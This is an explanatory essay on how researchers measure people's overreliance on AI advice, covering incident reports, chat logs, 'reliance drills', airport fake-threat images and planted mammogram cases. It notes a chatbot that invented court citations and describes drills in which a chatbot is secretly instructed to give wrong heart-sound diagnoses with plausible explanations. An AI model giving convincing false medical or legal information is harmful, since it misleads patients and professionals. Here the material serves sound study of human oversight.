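Incident reports can reveal overreliance that experimenters would not have thought to test. In 2023, for example, lawyers submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a chatbot had invented. The chatbot was clearly wrong because the cases don't exist, but most incidents are harder to judge.

Ibrahim and colleagues searched for overreliance in 1,339 reports from 2015 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They had three language models classify each report and counted an incident only if all three labeled it overreliance. One of the researchers then validated the models' ratings. The number of such incidents rose as AI use spread, and they made up a sustained share of all reported incidents over the decade.

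These counts can't show whether individual users have become more likely to overrely. If reports double while the number of AI-assisted decisions grows tenfold, reported incidents per decision fall by 80%. The number of reports also depends on whether anyone notices the harm, traces it to AI and considers it worth reporting. A doctor who follows wrong advice without hurting the patient, or who checks the advice and rejects it, will probably never appear in the database.

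Ibrahim and colleagues also defined overreliance differently from most experiments, including incidents in which people relied on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. Readers who know that something went wrong may judge the same amount of checking more harshly than they would have beforehand. The reports also rarely show what the person would have done without AI, so readers usually can't tell how much of the harm the AI caused.

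Chatbot logs include ordinary conversations, so they avoid the bias towards dramatic failures. Logs can show what people ask, whether they challenge an answer and whether they open its sources. But a log may end before the person makes a decision. If someone asks about a medicine and then types "thanks", they may follow the advice, ask a pharmacist or do nothing.

Signs of checking are ambiguous too. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who rely heavily on a chatbot but rarely check it may be overrelying, even when other measures look reassuring. But someone who opens none of the chatbot's sources may already know the answer or be checking it in another window. For writing and programming, the researchers propose measuring how much a person's draft differs from the final version. This could show how much of a chatbot's text someone kept, but a programmer who keeps every line may have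 tested the code thoroughly.

Many conversations also have no agreed correct answer. For questions about careers or relationships, Ibrahim and colleagues propose following people over days or weeks to see whether they achieved their goals and how they felt. This would provide outcomes that logs lack, but outcomes alone can't prove whether the advice was right or whether the person needed it. Someone who leaves a job after talking to a chatbot might have left anyway, and the log doesn't include their view from before the conversation.

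## Can a study have both control and realism?

A study can have some of the control of a laboratory experiment and some of the realism of everyday work if an organisation plants items with known answers in people's normal work. Laboratory tasks are artificial, and records of real work rarely include the right answers. Airports and at least one hospital have planted such items, but none of the items was wrong AI advice.

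### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose "reliance drills" in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. In a drill, an organisation secretly worsens the answers its AI system gives an employee and checks whether the employee notices. These drills resemble the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff.

Researchers can edit the AI's answers by hand or give a chatbot a hidden instruction to mislead. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini usually gave the right cause for an abnormal heart sound, but with such an instruction it gave the wrong one, along with a plausible explanation.

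The main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft replies to patients' emails. The drill has five steps:

1. **Choose the error.** It must be serious enough to affect a patient's health, but not so obvious that anyone would catch it.
2. **Assess the risk.** Most of these emails aren't urgent, and the software can stop the doctor from sending any email during the drill. Doctors can suspend drills when a patient needs a quick reply.
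3. **Run the drill.** The AI adds a little false medical information to about one email in 1,000. If the doctor tries to send it, the organisation flags the doctor as possibly overreliant.
4. **Look for harm.** Investigators check that no error escaped, explain the drill to the doctor and watch for effects on morale.
5. **Correct the overreliance.** The doctor gets a warning first, then training if the problem continues. If many doctors fail, the organisation may change how they use the AI or remove it.

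These safeguards work only if someone can stop the error in time. Hunter and colleagues advise more caution when decisions are hurried or irreversible, and would allow drills for nuclear command only in a training environment.

A drill doesn't record what the doctor would have done without AI. This matters little for the emails, since few doctors would have written the same false statement themselves, but it matters more for a hard diagnosis. A doctor who rewrites every draft would also pass every drill, so the organisation needs to record how often doctors reject good drafts.

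No organisation seems to have published results from a live drill. Swaroop and colleagues used a similar idea in their probe questions, but their participants were solving puzzles online. Hunter and colleagues also outlined a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted errors followed by feedback. They suggest adding a fourth group that would see the planted errors but get no feedback, which would show whether any effect comes from the feedback. This trial doesn't seem to have taken place either.

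### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Airports have much more experience with planted tests. Cormier and Fobes were already studying the tests' effectiveness for the US Federal Aviation Administration in 1996. Screening software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake item, in case the bag also contains a real threat.

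The system measures the share of fake threats that each screener detects. Under European Union rules, screeners who detect too few must take extra training. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this score is good enough for such decisions. The study analysed almost 1.2 million fake threats that 728 screeners had seen at a European airport over four years.

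When screeners detected fewer than 90% of the fake threats on average, showing each screener about 100 fake threats gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job, which required 159 to 324 fake threats per screener, depending on the period. The number rose over the years because screeners got better at detecting the fakes, so their scores differed less. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise images that the airport used repeatedly.

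Scoring one person with reliance drills at the suggested rate would take far longer. A doctor who sends 20 AI-drafted emails on each of 200 working days would face about four drills a year and need 25 years to reach 100. Doctors may need a different number, but four is clearly too few. One failure is a good reason to remind a doctor, but not to penalise them. Drills could still measure a whole organisation, since 500 such doctors would face about 2,000 drills a year, enough to estimate their average failure rate to within about 2 percentage points.

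Scores on fake threats also have to predict how well screeners detect real ones. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items. Those who scored one standard deviation above average on fake threats had almost 50% higher odds of catching a real item, or a detection rate of about 85% instead of 79%. But screeners detected fake threats more often than real items, so the score is better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real items they miss.

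Some of the fakes may be too easy to spot because they look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visible flaws in about one in six images, with only a small effect on detection. Planted AI errors could also be too easy to spot if their style differs from that of the AI's usual answers.

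These tests measure whether screeners find a threat, not whether they follow advice. The X-ray machines that Buser and colleagues studied had no automatic explosive detection, so they gave screeners no recommendation. The tests are also safer than reliance drills, because the fake gun a screener misses was never in the bag, whereas a doctor who accepts a false diagnosis could harm a real patient.

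### Known cancers in routine mammogram reading

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. They gave the cases fictitious names and identity numbers and kept the results out of the official records. The radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, but they found out that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it. None reported recognising a test case.

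Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session.

| | Normal work | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed during normal work.

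Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses to the rarity of cancer in normal work. The laboratory also differed in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them, but Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful there. Nobody can run the ideal comparison, because radiologists would notice immediately if half of their patients had cancer. Still, the result supports the suspicion that experiments with frequent AI errors make people look more watchful than they are at work.

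The study measured missed cancers rather than overreliance. The cases included marks from computer-aided detection software, but the researchers didn't vary the marks. If they had randomly assigned each case correct marks, wrong marks or no marks, they could have measured how much wrong advice changed the radiologists' decisions. The patients would have been fictitious, so following the advice wouldn't have harmed anyone.

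This combination of fictitious cases and wrong advice is probably the best available compromise between control and realism. It would need more cases than Evans and colleagues used. If 25 cancers were shown with wrong marks and 25 with no marks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in miss rates would extend roughly 27 percentage points either way, so several hospitals would have to take part. The method also suits only work that people do from images or files. Researchers can't easily insert a fictitious patient into a ward round or a fictitious defendant into a courtroom. For such work, they may have to wait for accidental errors, such as the faulty risk scores in Allegheny County.

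### The costs of planting errors at work

Employees may feel unable to refuse a test that their employer wants, and failing it could affect their careers. They can agree in advance to occasional unannounced tests, as the radiologists did, which addresses much of this problem if they can refuse without penalty. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also calls for an ethics board's approval and a debriefing when a study uses deception. But managers who run drills as routine risk control might not seek such approval, even though failing a drill can harm an employee more than failing a puzzle harms a research participant. A drill may also use real patients' emails, and Hunter and colleagues' plan doesn't include asking the patients for consent.

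Blocking an email doesn't prevent all harm, because the doctor has still read the false information and might repeat it to another patient before the debriefing. Correcting the error within seconds, as the airport software does, makes this unlikely. A wrong decision on a fictitious case doesn't directly harm a patient, but the case still takes time away from real patients. In the mammogram study, each radiologist read only about eight extra cases over nine months.

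Drills could make employees distrust a sound system, because planted errors make it look less reliable than it is. The distortion is greater when the system rarely fails. Planting one error in every 1,000 emails raises the total from 10 to 11 if the AI already makes 10 errors per 1,000, but it makes errors 11 times as common if the AI makes only one per 10,000. Investigators can reduce the damage by telling people which errors they planted. Hunter and colleagues also worry that employees will avoid drills by switching to AI tools that nobody monitors. An organisation can check whether drills are causing underreliance by seeing if people start rejecting more correct advice.

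People who expect tests may check the AI's advice more carefully than usual. An employer might welcome this, and airports plant fake threats partly to keep screeners alert. But it biases the research, because the results may not apply to workplaces without tests. Making tests rare and hard to recognise should reduce the bias but can't eliminate it, since people who have consented know that tests are possible. The bias probably lowers the measured rate of overreliance, so a high rate is strong evidence of a problem but a low rate is only weak reassurance.

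People can also learn the wrong lesson from tests. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only encounter fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake. They recommend continuing covert tests to remind screeners that a threat can be real. Similarly, a doctor who has been through many drills might dismiss a real AI error as another test and not report it.

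### Testing one assumption at a time

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by planting errors in live work only after safer studies have justified it. The guidelines for AI trials distinguish proof of concept, efficacy, effectiveness and implementation phases, but don't prescribe an order. They also recommend that researchers state their assumptions before collecting data and identify the follow-up studies that their conclusions need.

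Suppose researchers want to know whether doctors rely less on wrong AI advice if they answer before seeing it. They could run six studies comparing what happens when people see the advice before answering and after, with each later study testing an assumption that the previous one left untested.

| Study | Assumption it tests |
|---|---|
| Lay people solve puzzles, and 40% of the advice is wrong | Answering first reduces overreliance |
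| Lay people solve the same puzzles, and 3% of the advice is wrong | The benefit remains when errors are rare |
| Doctors solve those puzzles | The benefit applies to doctors as well as lay people |
| Doctors judge old patient cases in a laboratory | The benefit extends to medical decisions |
| Doctors judge fictitious cases during normal work | Doctors behave the same way when they don't know which cases are tests |
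| Hospital teams use one format for a year | Following fewer planted errors leads to better care |

If the benefit disappears when doctors move from puzzles to patient cases, the change of task is probably the reason, because the participants and the error rate have stayed the same. Researchers can also stop early if a format fails in the laboratory, since there is then little reason to test it in a hospital.

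In writing tasks, researchers can plant errors in an AI's drafts. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a study that put invented source content into an AI-assisted writing task and recorded whether people copied, added to, edited or corrected the text. These responses are more informative than a choice between accepting and rejecting advice.

The main obstacle is the number of participants. If each person sees one wrong recommendation, about 340 people are enough to detect a fall in overreliance from 60% to 45% with 80% power. Detecting that the fall is 15 points larger among lay people than among doctors takes about four times as many people (1,360), half of them doctors. The guidelines recommend a stricter threshold for new claims (p < 0.005), which would raise both numbers by about 70%.

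The year-long hospital study should assign whole teams to a format, because colleagues copy each other's habits. Researchers would also need to check that doctors answer before looking at the advice, and to record harms such as loss of skill in both groups. By the end of the year, the hospital may have replaced the AI with a newer version, and the result might not apply to that version.

### Choosing a design

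No single study is best for every question about overreliance, so the choice of design depends on what researchers most need to know.

| Question | Best design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What causes overreliance? | A laboratory experiment that randomly varies one factor, such as time pressure | The factor may have a larger or smaller effect at work |
| How common is it in a given job? | Fictitious cases with randomly assigned correct, wrong or no AI advice, mixed into normal work | People may be more careful because they know that tests are possible |
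| Do skills decline? | A trial that randomly gives some staff AI for months and tests everyone without it before and afterwards | Staff in the group without AI may use it secretly, which would hide a decline |
| Does a remedy work? | A trial that randomly assigns whole teams to use the remedy or not, and measures both planted errors and real outcomes | It needs many teams and may take so long that the AI changes |
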